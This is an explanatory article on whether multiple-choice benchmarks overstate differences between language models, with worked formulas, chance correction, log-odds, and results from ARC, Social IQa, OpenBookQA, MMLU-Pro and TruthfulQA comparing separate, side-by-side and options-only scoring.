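# Do multiple-choice benchmarks overstate the differences between language models? The evidence, and the case for testing problem-solving directly

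## How multiple-choice scores are made and what a gap between two scores means

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers and researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. If one model scores 80% and another 55%, some of the 25-point gap may come from a difference in how well they use the answer choices, though most readers will take the whole gap as a measure of how much better the higher scorer is at solving the problems.

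The stem of a multiple-choice question is the question without its answers. The options are the answers that come with it. One option is right, and the rest are distractors, wrong answers written to look plausible. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 1/k with k options, or 25% with four. The gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same questions in the same format.

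### One question in three formats

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses a school science question as an example: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity, and the answer is energy. An evaluator can put this question to a model in three ways.

| Format | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
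| --- | --- | --- |
| Side-by-side scoring | The stem and all four options, with the letters A to D | The letter it names, or the letter it finds most probable |
| Separate scoring | The stem with one option after it, in a separate run for each option | The option whose text it finds most probable after the stem |
| Free response | The stem alone | Whatever it writes, which a grader compares with "energy" |

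In side-by-side scoring, as in a school exam, the model sees all the options together and can compare "energy" with "fuel" and "electricity". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as an advantage over separate scoring. Seeing the options together also lets a model that does not know the answer rule out those that look wrong and choose among the rest.

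Separate scoring works because a language model assigns a probability to any string of text. The evaluator computes the probability of "fuel" after the stem, does the same for "energy" and the other two options, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Since the model never receives the options together, it cannot eliminate any of them, and their order cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

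An option can be improbable for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. Each additional word multiplies the probability by another factor below one, which favours short options over long ones. Unusual wording also lowers an option's probability. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running these tests, lists the usual corrections. One divides the logarithm of the option's probability by the option's length in characters or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). Another computes ln(P(option | stem) / P(option | no stem)), which measures how much the stem raises the option's probability. These corrections can select different options, so separate scoring is a family of methods. None of them works well for an option such as "none of the above", whose probability as a continuation means very little.

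*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) traces separate scoring to the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 and side-by-side scoring to the paper that introduced MMLU, and reports that neither method gives higher accuracy on every test. Both remain common. Separate scoring is now used mostly for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) explains that this is because confining a model to the listed candidates yields usable results even when the model is only half-trained. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses separate scoring for base models and written answers for models that can follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) includes a hybrid method in which the model sees all the options, without letters, and the evaluator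 then scores the full text of each.

In free response, the model is given no answer options. It may write "energy", "forms of energy", or a paragraph about waves and particles that eventually reaches the answer, and someone has to decide which of these count as correct.

### Why multiple choice became the standard

That last problem is the main reason. Most questions have many acceptable answers once paraphrases count, and no evaluator can list them all in advance. Offering options reduces the acceptable answers to a single letter. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the format but still describes its grading as "fast, objective, and easy to automate".

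Multiple choice became popular for testing people for the same reasons. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber trace the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which was meant to measure reading comprehension efficiently. The US Army adopted it for intelligence tests in 1917. Marking by hand slowed testing until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on marking machines.

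Multiple choice measures problem-solving only indirectly. It tests whether a model can tell a right answer from particular wrong ones, while people who use these models mostly want them to produce an answer. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only 7.2% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something. By their count, 71% of the evaluation tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. They add that models are not consistent between the two skills, so a model that recognises good answers may not write them.

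An indirect measure can still be a good one. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, observe that evaluators kept using multiple choice partly because scores had tracked performance on practical tasks well enough. If models' skill at producing answers increased in proportion to their skill at recognising them, testing recognition would work almost as well for comparing two models.

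### Inflation, reordering and overstatement

Critics of the format make three complaints that are easy to confuse. Suppose two models score 60% and 50% in free response.

The answer options might lift the two models' scores to 80% and 70%. Both scores are then inflated, and 80% overstates the share of problems the better model can solve, but the gap is still 10 points. The options might instead lift the scores to 70% and 75%, which reverses the order and halves the gap. They overstate the difference between the models if they lift the scores to 85% and 65%, which keeps the order but doubles the gap.

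Evidence for one complaint is often weak evidence for another. Studies showing that models can often pick the right option without seeing the stem, for example, establish that something other than problem-solving can enter the scores. They leave open whether strong models get more of it than weak ones, and the overstatement claim turns on that. Chandak and colleagues make a related distinction between inflation and reordering: a method can be wrong about absolute ability and still identify the better of two models. (They go on to report that rankings do change when models answer freely.)

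### A simple model of the gap

Let s be the share of questions that a model can solve unaided. On the remaining questions, a share 1 − s, it has to do what it can with the options. Let g be its success rate there. Its multiple-choice score is then

p = s + (1 − s)g.

A model that guesses blindly among four options has g = 0.25. If it always rules out one distractor and guesses among the rest, g is 0.33, and if it always rules out two, g is 0.50. To get above 0.50, it needs some positive indication of which option is right or must sometimes rule out all three distractors.

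Now take a stronger model, with s₁ and g₁, and a weaker one, with s₂ and g₂. Subtracting one score from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = (s₁ − s₂) + (1 − s₁)g₁ − (1 − s₂)g₂.

Adding and subtracting (1 − s₁)g₂ and collecting terms turns this into

p₁ − p₂ = (s₁ − s₂)(1 − g₂) + (1 − s₁)(g₁ − g₂).

The product (s₁ − s₂)(1 − g₂) is the real gap in problem-solving, reduced because the weaker model has more unsolved questions to guess on and so gains more points by guessing. The product (1 − s₁)(g₁ − g₂) is the difference in skill at using the options, on the questions that the stronger model cannot solve. It is zero if the two models use the options equally well.

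If s₁ = 0.60 and s₂ = 0.40, and both models guess blindly (g = 0.25), the scores are 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 15, so guessing alone makes multiple choice understate differences.

The opposite result occurs when s₁ = 0.50 and s₂ = 0.40, with g₁ = 0.60 and g₂ = 0.25. The scores are then 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 80% and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%, so a real gap of 10 points becomes 25. The difference in problem-solving accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the difference in using the options accounts for the other 17.5.

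It is not enough, then, for the stronger model to be somewhat better with options. The options add (1 − s)g to a model's score, and the gap grows only if they add more to the stronger model's score than to the weaker one's:

(1 − s₁)g₁ > (1 − s₂)g₂.

The stronger model is at a disadvantage here because it has fewer unsolved questions on which to gain points. If s is 0.50 for the stronger model and 0.40 for the weaker one, and the weaker model guesses blindly, the format overstates the gap whenever g₁ is above 0.30. If s is 0.60 and 0.40, g₁ has to exceed 0.375. If s is 0.90 and 0.70 and g₂ is 0.40, g₁ would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible, so the format can only understate that gap. Overstatement happens most easily between models of similar ability on a test that leaves both with many unsolved questions.

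Multiple-choice scores can understate the gap between real models. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) merged the options of several questions into one list and had models match each question to its answer, so that ruling out three wrong options was no longer enough to find the right one. On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages, they pooled five questions and 20 options at a time. The gap between the best and the worst of eleven models grew from 25 points to 46. Pooling also lowers the chance level from 1/4 to 1/20, but if both models had been guessing blindly on every question they could not solve, this would have widened the gap only to about 32 points. The larger increase suggests that the weakest model had been relying heavily on elimination. However, the test still measures recognition, and all the models answered with extended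 reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length about the options.

The formula assumes that the options never mislead a model that could have solved the question, but sometimes they do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) notes that success on an item can fall below chance when a wrong option systematically attracts models. A model may also be able to identify the right answer but fail to connect it to a letter. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, during training and found that its side-by-side scores on MMLU stayed at chance until it had been trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, although separate scoring had shown much earlier that it could identify some of the right answers.

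To allow for this, let m be the share of solvable questions that a model gets wrong because of the options. The score becomes p = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)g. Suppose s is 0.50 for one model and 0.40 for the other, both guess blindly (g = 0.25), and the options mislead only the weaker model, with m = 0.20. The scores are 62.5% and 47%, so a 10-point gap has grown to 15.5 points. A gap that widens when options appear therefore does not by itself prove that the stronger model is exploiting them, because the weaker model may be bad at taking multiple-choice tests.

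### Chance correction, ceilings and log-odds

The comparison so far has been in percentage points, but a point means different things in different formats, partly because the score expected from guessing varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, gives the example of a score of 0.5, which is no better than chance when the chance level is 1/2 but is above chance when the level is 1/4.

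Chance-corrected accuracy puts the formats on a common footing:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four options, the corrected score is (4p − 1)/3. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and answering every question correctly scores 1. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests models on audiovisual art and varies the number of options from question to question, uses the same correction and gives negative scores to models that do worse than chance. For two models that score 70% and 55% and guess blindly on the questions they can't solve, the correction gives exactly 60% and 40%, the shares they can solve unaided.

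The correction works there because both models were guessing blindly. It does not account for elimination or clues. Scores of 80% and 55% become 73% and 40%, a gap of 33 points when the real gap was 10. With k options, the correction multiplies every gap by k/(k − 1), so it widens a gap that is already overstated. Raman and colleagues adjust in the other direction. They add the expected gain from blind guessing to the free-response score (for four options, 0.75 times the score plus 0.25) and treat any multiple-choice accuracy beyond that as exploitation of the options.

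Scores are also subject to a ceiling effect: two models that can each answer nearly every question will score nearly the same, however much they differ on harder material. Answer options make models reach this ceiling sooner. If s is 0.90 for one model and 0.75 for the other, and both have g = 0.60, they score 96% and 90%, so a 15-point gap in s becomes a 6-point gap in score. The ceiling can be below 100% because some answer keys contain errors, and a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong.

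Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They examined the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and rated 29 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with closed formats, so removing the answer options is not a general solution to saturation.

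Because scores have a floor and a ceiling, they follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model this curve as score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. In the flat parts of the curve, models with very different capabilities get nearly the same score. They give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two very early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

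Converting scores to log-odds straightens the S-shaped curve. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They are 0 at 50% and grow without limit towards 100%. A step from 55% to 65% adds 0.42, while a step from 85% to 95% adds 1.21 because it cuts the error rate by two thirds. The Rasch model, a theory of testing, uses this scale. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applies the model to a university physics test. In the model, the log-odds that a person answers an item correctly equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, so the difference in log-odds between two people is the same on every item.

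The gap between two models in percentage points depends on how hard the questions are, even when their gap in log-odds stays the same. If two models are exactly 1 apart in log-odds, the stronger one gets 73% on questions where the weaker one gets 50%, a gap of 23 points. On easier questions, where the weaker one gets 90%, the stronger one gets 96%, a gap of 6 points. Supplying answer options makes a question easier, so it can change the gap in points in the same way.

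The table below compares the two worked examples with a third case, in which the answer options greatly raise both models' scores. The log-odds for multiple choice use chance-corrected scores.

| Free response | Multiple choice, four options | Gap in points | Multiple-choice gap after chance correction | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 40% | 70% and 55% | 20 → 15 | 20 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
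| 50% and 40% | 80% and 55% | 10 → 25 | 33 | 0.41 → 1.42 |
| 60% and 40% | 95% and 80% | 20 → 15 | 20 | 0.81 → 1.63 |

The choice of scale matters most with scores of 95% and 80%. Here the answer options narrow the gap in raw points, leave it unchanged after chance correction, and double it in log-odds. With scores of 80% and 55%, the options widen the gap on every scale, which is a much safer basis for a claim of overstatement.

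Log-odds have drawbacks too. They exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 99% and 99.5% differ by one question but by 0.70 in log-odds, almost as much as 40% and 60%. The Rasch model also assumes that a single number can describe each test-taker, and Ho and colleagues make the same assumption about language models while conceding that it is false. Percentage-point gaps on free-response tests are a better guide to how many more tasks a better model will complete. Log-odds are more useful for checking whether a format has changed the distance between two models or has only moved both of them along the curve.

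Psychologists have the same problem with memory experiments, where the size of one effect often seems to depend on another factor. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* warns that transforming proportion-correct scores can make such a pattern appear or disappear, unless the plotted lines cross. For language models, the lines cross when two models swap ranks between formats. Chance correction and log-odds both preserve the order of models within a format, so neither can remove a swap, but a finding that the gap grew or shrank needs checking on more than one scale.

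## Options scored one at a time or side by side: the ARC and Social IQa results

The smallest change of format keeps the question, the options and the answer key the same and changes only whether the model sees the options together (side-by-side scoring) or one per run (separate scoring). Researchers have tested the same models on the same questions both ways many times, and the gap between the models' scores often changes a great deal.

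### How separate scoring picks an answer

Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, uses the question "How is a pond different from a lake?" One option is "Ponds have moving water", which is wrong. Another is "Ponds are smaller and shallower", which is right. The evaluator feeds the model the stem followed by one option and records the probability of each token of that option, given everything before it. Adding the logarithms gives the option's score:

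ln P(option | stem) = ln P(token 1 | stem) + ln P(token 2 | stem, token 1) + …

The evaluator then does the same for every other option. Suppose the sums are −12.0 for "moving water", which is wrong, and −13.5 for "smaller and shallower", which is right. The wrong option has the higher score, but the right one is longer, at 31 characters against 23. Dividing by length gives −0.52 per character for the wrong option and −0.44 for the right one, so the evaluator takes the right option as the model's answer.

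Scoring options one at a time works tolerably when each can be judged on its own. It fails for questions like "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", another of Borchmann's examples. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse or an elephant. Its probability given the question alone is the same in both cases. A model would get every version right only if its probabilities ranked all animals by weight, and learning to predict text doesn't encourage that ranking. "Elephant" is a likely word after such a question, but "chicken" may be just as likely as "puppy", even in a model that could easily identify the heavier of the two.

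### ARC Easy and ARC Challenge

ARC is a collection of school science questions in two sets, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. Borchmann had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the questions by whether someone could answer them without seeing the other options. It classified 21% of ARC Easy and 31% of ARC Challenge as "unanswerable" that way. Many developers nevertheless scored each ARC option separately. When Borchmann ran both formats on ARC Challenge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% with the options scored separately and 93% with them shown side by side.

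Questions like the one about mass cannot account for all of that 29-point rise. If the model had been guessing on all 31% of questions of this kind, and then got every one right, it would have gained 0.31 × 75 = 23 points. The rest must come from other questions, where separate scoring may have penalised an oddly worded right answer, or where seeing the list let the model rule out distractors. Borchmann treats separate scoring as an unnecessary obstacle, since people taking the test see all the options. That is a good argument when the aim is to compare models with people, but it doesn't settle how much of the rise comes from knowledge that separate scoring had hidden and how much from elimination.

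The wording of a question is also a poor guide to whether a model needs to see the full list of options. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models in both formats. They wrote grammatical rules for deciding which format suits a question, labelled a sample of questions by those rules, and trained a classifier on the labels. Compared with using each model's better format throughout, letting the classifier choose the format for each question lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on ARC Challenge and by 17 points on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. Many questions that look answerable one option at a time are evidently much easier for models with the full list.

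Side-by-side scoring also narrows the gap between models' scores on the two ARC sets. Mistral Large scored 18 points lower on ARC Challenge than on ARC Easy with separate scoring and 3 points lower with side-by-side scoring, the sixfold reduction Borchmann reports. For Llama 3.1 70B the gap fell from 20 points to 5, and for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B only from 25 to 11. Borchmann concludes that the difficulty of ARC Challenge was mainly an artifact of the scoring.

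That conclusion depends heavily on measuring the gap in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B scores 98% on ARC Easy with the options side by side, so the easier set had almost no room to keep its lead. With separate scoring, the model made a little over twice as many errors on ARC Challenge as on ARC Easy (36% and 16%). Side by side, it made three and a half times as many (7% and 2%). In chance-corrected log-odds, the gap between the sets is about 1.2 with separate scoring and 1.3 side by side. Mistral Large's gap does shrink on that scale, but only from about 1.2 to 1.0. ARC Challenge is still the harder set, although these models get very little of it wrong when the options are side by side.

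### People and models on Social IQa

Social IQa tests common sense about social situations, with three options per question. In one item that Lee and colleagues reproduce, Sydney passes a homeless woman, has no money to give her, and feels bad afterwards. The options for describing Sydney are "sympathetic", "like a person who was unable to help" and "incredulous". The first two are both true of Sydney, so choosing the best description requires comparing them.

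Borchmann found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 52% on Social IQa when each answer option was scored separately and 76% when the options were shown side by side. Qwen 2.5 72B went from 63% to 81%. With separate scoring, strong models trailed people by about 30 points, and some researchers had cited that gap as a sign that language models lack social intelligence. With the options side by side, the best model trailed by 5 points. On OpenBookQA, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 47% with separate scoring and 96% with the options side by side, which is above the human score of 92%.

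The old comparison was between people who saw all the options together and models that were given one option at a time, so much of the models' deficit came from the difference in format. Comparing two models avoids this problem as long as both take the test in the same format.

### The spread across twelve models

Borchmann's data can help show whether showing the options side by side raises all models' scores equally, though the paper is mostly about other gaps. *In Case You Missed It*, the preprint of the same study, lists scores in both formats for twelve base models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on each test and the spread, or difference, between them.

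| Test | Separate scoring | Side-by-side scoring | Spread in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge | 47.3% to 70.7% | 70.2% to 92.2% | 23.4 → 22.0 |
| Social IQa | 49.4% to 58.3% | 60.0% to 78.6% | 8.9 → 18.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6% to 49.6% | 59.0% to 88.4% | 11.0 → 29.4 |

On ARC Challenge, the spread between the highest and lowest scores hardly changes when options are presented side by side, but the models' ranking does. Qwen 14B rises from last place with separate scoring, at 47.3%, to fifth side by side, at 86.6%. It gains 39 points, compared with 15 for Llama 65B. Without Qwen 14B, the spread grows from 17.5 points with separate scoring to 22.0 side by side. With all twelve models included, the spread also grows by two other measures. The lowest scorer makes 1.8 times as many errors as the highest with separate scoring and 3.8 times as many side by side, and the spread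 in chance-corrected log-odds rises from 1.3 to 1.7.

The Social IQa spread doubles in points and nearly doubles in log-odds (0.63 to 1.15) when the options are scored side by side. With separate scoring, ten of the twelve models score between 49.4% and 52.5%, so the test barely distinguishes them. Side by side, the same ten range from 60.0% to 72.9%. Llama 65B and the much newer Llama 3 70B are less than a point apart with separate scoring and almost 13 points apart side by side. It is hard to believe that they are equally capable, because they are about 9 points apart on ARC Challenge even with separate scoring. Separate scoring therefore probably understates differences on Social IQa, though these results don't rule out that side-by-side scoring overstates them.

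The OpenBookQA results are another reason to distrust scores from options scored one at a time. DeepSeek V2 comes last of the twelve models, with 38.6%, when the evaluator corrects for length, but first, with 62.4%, when the evaluator instead divides each option's probability by its probability without the stem. The spread between models is small under both corrections (11.0 and 8.8 points), so the choice of correction affects the ranking more than differences between the models do.

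The one clear case of overstatement in this material comes from comparing scores obtained in different formats. Developers rarely state which format they used, so Borchmann worked it out by reproducing their published scores. Meta seems to have switched from separate to side-by-side scoring between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gap of 35.5 points. In Borchmann's own runs, the gap is 6.8 points when both models are given one option at a time and 11.7 when both see all the options together. Mistral AI's reported scores for two of its Mixtral models are 31.6 points apart, compared with 10.8 and 8.5 in matched formats. The published gaps are about three to five times as large as the gaps in matched formats.

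### Models that know the answer and miss the letter

All of Borchmann's twelve models can cope with lettered options. Weaker models often can't, even when they can identify the right answer.

Gu and colleagues saw this in 2024 when they tested 15 base models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, for their OLMES standard. Each prompt included five solved examples. On ARC Challenge, eight of the models scored between 24% and 28%, about chance, with the options side by side, and between 31% and 50% when each option was scored separately. Falcon-7B had an especially large gap on ARC Easy, with 80.6% when options were scored separately and 25.3% when they were side by side.

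Such a model makes stronger models look much better by comparison. The table compares Falcon-7B with Llama 3 8B, a model of nearly the same size that handles letters well. The last column follows the OLMES rule of testing every model in both formats and keeping its higher score.

| Test | Gap, separate scoring | Gap, side-by-side scoring | Gap, each model's better format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
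| ARC Easy | 6.0 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.4 | 52.1 | 29.6 |
| Social IQa | 2.5 | 36.3 | 10.1 |
| MMLU | 9.0 | 38.6 | 24.5 |

The 67-point gap on ARC Easy is almost worthless as a measure of how much more science Llama 3 8B knows. But the 6-point gap from separate scoring may be too small. Gu and colleagues argue that separate scoring limits strong models' scores. Llama 3 70B, the largest model they tested, gets only 69.0% on ARC Challenge when the options are scored separately, compared with 93.7% when they are presented side by side.

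Using each model's better format avoids lowering Falcon's score because of its trouble with letters, and it is a practical way to follow a model through training. But it again compares scores from different formats. On ARC Challenge, it compares Falcon's 49.7% with options scored separately to Llama's 79.3% with options shown side by side, and 22 points of Llama's score come from the change of format.

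Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, propose a different remedy for models that are still in training. They first train the model briefly on other multiple-choice questions, so that it learns to answer with a letter, and then give it the real test with the options side by side. This improved multiple-choice performance on all but one of their test sets. Another advantage is that every model is tested in the same format. But the extra training might also teach a model to eliminate distractors, which would distort the scores in a different way.

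Lee and colleagues found that larger models can have this problem too. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they compared the base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, with Mistral AI's instruction-trained version. When the options are scored one at a time, the two versions are practically equal, at 81.0% and 80.7%. When the options are presented side by side, the base version gets 25.2% and the instruction-trained one 86.3%. Adding one solved example to the prompt raises the base version to 74.6%, and ten raise it to 82.0%, which leaves it 12 points behind instead of 61. Most of the original gap therefore came from the base version's failure to interpret the prompt correctly.

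The same failure can reverse the order of two models. With no examples and the options shown side by side, Qwen3-14B scores 26.9% on HellaSwag, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scores 57.1%. When each option is scored separately, Qwen3-14B leads, 76.3% to 70.8%.

### The 22-model comparison on ARC Challenge

Lee and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged from 30.4% to 51.2% when the options were scored one at a time, and from 44.3% to 93.9% when they were scored side by side. Scoring the options side by side widened the spread from 20.8 points to 49.7, and from 1.9 to 3.5 in chance-corrected log-odds.

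The spread widens with side-by-side scoring mainly because the strong models gain much more, not because small models fail with letters. Even the lowest side-by-side scorer, Llama 3.2 1B, does better in that format (44.3%) than with separate scoring (35.5%), a gain of about 9 points. Mistral Small's instruction-trained version gains 43 points.

Part of that difference is due to how Lee and colleagues set up separate scoring. Their prompt contains only the question, with no "Answer:" after it to signal that an answer should come next. Adding ten solved examples supplies that cue and helps the strong models far more. Qwen3-14B-Base rises from 42.1% to 66.7%, while Llama 3.2 1B rises only from 35.5% to 38.2%. This widens the spread with separate scoring from 20.8 points to 32.1. The spread with side-by-side scoring also grows, to 61.8 points, partly because the examples lower Llama 3.2 1B's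 score to 32.5%. A large difference between the formats remains, but the separate scores without examples were unusually low.

The choice of models explains much of why the spread more than doubles here but stayed level in Borchmann's data. All twelve of Borchmann's models score above 70% side by side, but five of Lee and colleagues' models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, do not. Without those five, the spread on ARC Challenge grows from 15.9 points when options are scored one at a time to 20.2 side by side, which is much closer to Borchmann's result. This is a rough check, because dropping models by their side-by-side score is bound to limit the side-by-side spread. Showing the options changes the distances modestly among models that are already good at the test, but makes them far larger when very small models are included.

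### Asking for a probability, one option at a time

The gap between models narrowed most in a 2025 study by Silveira, Lima and colleagues, *Small vs. Large Language Models*. They tested eleven models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters on 632 questions from ENEM and BLUEX, two collections of Portuguese-language university entrance exams. When the models were given all the options together, without solved examples, their accuracy ranged from 17.3% to 69.9%, a spread of 52.6 points. The researchers then showed the models one option at a time, asked for the probability that it was correct, and took the option with the highest probability as the answer. The spread fell to 18.6 points, and to 11.4 when the prompt included a solved example.

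Silveira and colleagues take this as a sign that careful prompting can make small models competitive. Tucano-2B, a Portuguese model, does rise from 23.8% to 37.1%, so its lettered answers may well understate its knowledge. But the spread shrinks mostly because the best model, with 8 billion parameters, drops from 69.9% to 39.4%. That drop accounts for about 31 of the 41 points of narrowing, and the rise in the lowest score accounts for the other 11 or so, allowing for rounding. A format in which the best model loses nearly half its correct answers is a poor standard for deciding that the original gap was too big.

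The method also differs from separate scoring because Silveira and colleagues had the models write down a number, which is a skill of its own that small models may lack entirely. Another reason to doubt the figures with a solved example is that they probably come from the ENEM set alone, since nine of the eleven match whole numbers of questions out of the 132 in that set. If so, the 2.3 points between Tucano-2B and the best model amount to three questions.

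## Choosing the right option without seeing the question

Sometimes the options alone give away the answer. To measure how much they reveal, Chandak and colleagues removed the questions and fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from the options. If a benchmark came with a training set, they used that. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test set and tested it on the other half. Any accuracy above chance on the held-out items has to come from the options.

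| Test | Chance level | Options only | After chance correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

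On MMMU-Pro, the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. The GoldenSwag result is especially awkward because that subset was designed to reduce this problem.

Chandak and colleagues treat the scores as lower bounds, since a better classifier might find more patterns. On a test with two options, the best possible classifier scores (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the pairs with the right option first and the pairs with the right option second. TV is 0 if nothing in the texts distinguishes the two arrangements, and 1 if something always does. A score of 83% on TruthfulQA therefore implies that TV is at least 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.66, which is also the chance-corrected score.

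Much of this skill came from the fine-tuning. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone, 13 points above chance, compared with 31 points after fine-tuning. A model that takes the test in the normal way also lacks this fine-tuning, unless its developers trained it on similar questions.

### What gives the right option away

Chandak and colleagues found two questions that their classifier answered correctly and in which the right option looks different from the others. One, from MMLU-Pro, asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0", without a unit. The other question is about the parts of a cell that bacteria lack. Its right option lists six components, while each of the other nine lists three.

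Length can also reveal a wrong answer. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3 (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026, *Judging by the Cover*).

Distractors written by language models seem to make the right option easier to pick without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. That lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options.

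*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks against a rubric for writing exam questions. It flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and a second correct option in 10% and 22%. A second correct option lowers scores without making the problem harder. In one question about the change in an atomic number, for example, the marked answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change".

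A model may also infer the question from the options. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could use a shallow trick and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. The second route uses some of the knowledge that the question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) reports that reasoning models do infer missing questions this way.

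### TruthfulQA and its repair

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that people often get wrong because of a misconception. They intended models to answer in their own words. To help graders recognise as many answers as possible, they wrote reference answers that were often paraphrases of one another. They also made a multiple-choice version, with one right answer and four or five wrong ones, and scored each option separately, so models could not use the paraphrases as clues.

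Other evaluators later began to show all the options at once. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), pointed out that this lets a test-taker look for the answer by comparing the options. One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. In five of the options you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself, and in the sixth nothing happens, so a test-taker can pick the odd one out. A test-taker can also rule out any two options that mean the same thing, because only one answer is right. Turner calculated that a simple decision tree built on these two tricks could reach 79.6% without the question. When a language model judged how the options compared, the tree got about two thirds right, still far above chance.

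The benchmark's makers responded with a version with only two options, so neither is the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that they picked each wrong option by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it similar to the right one in format and length where they could.

They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old version much. Scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and nearly all models did better with two options. They reasoned that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been giving useful hints.

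The argument from higher scores is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses blindly between two options on the rest scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% on the new version. If it had used the paraphrases on the old version to get 45% of its unsolved questions right, about double what guessing would give, it would have scored only 78% there. The comparison therefore rules out heavy exploitation of the paraphrases but still allows a good deal of milder exploitation. The correlation is better evidence, because a model that relied unusually heavily on the paraphrases should have stood out.

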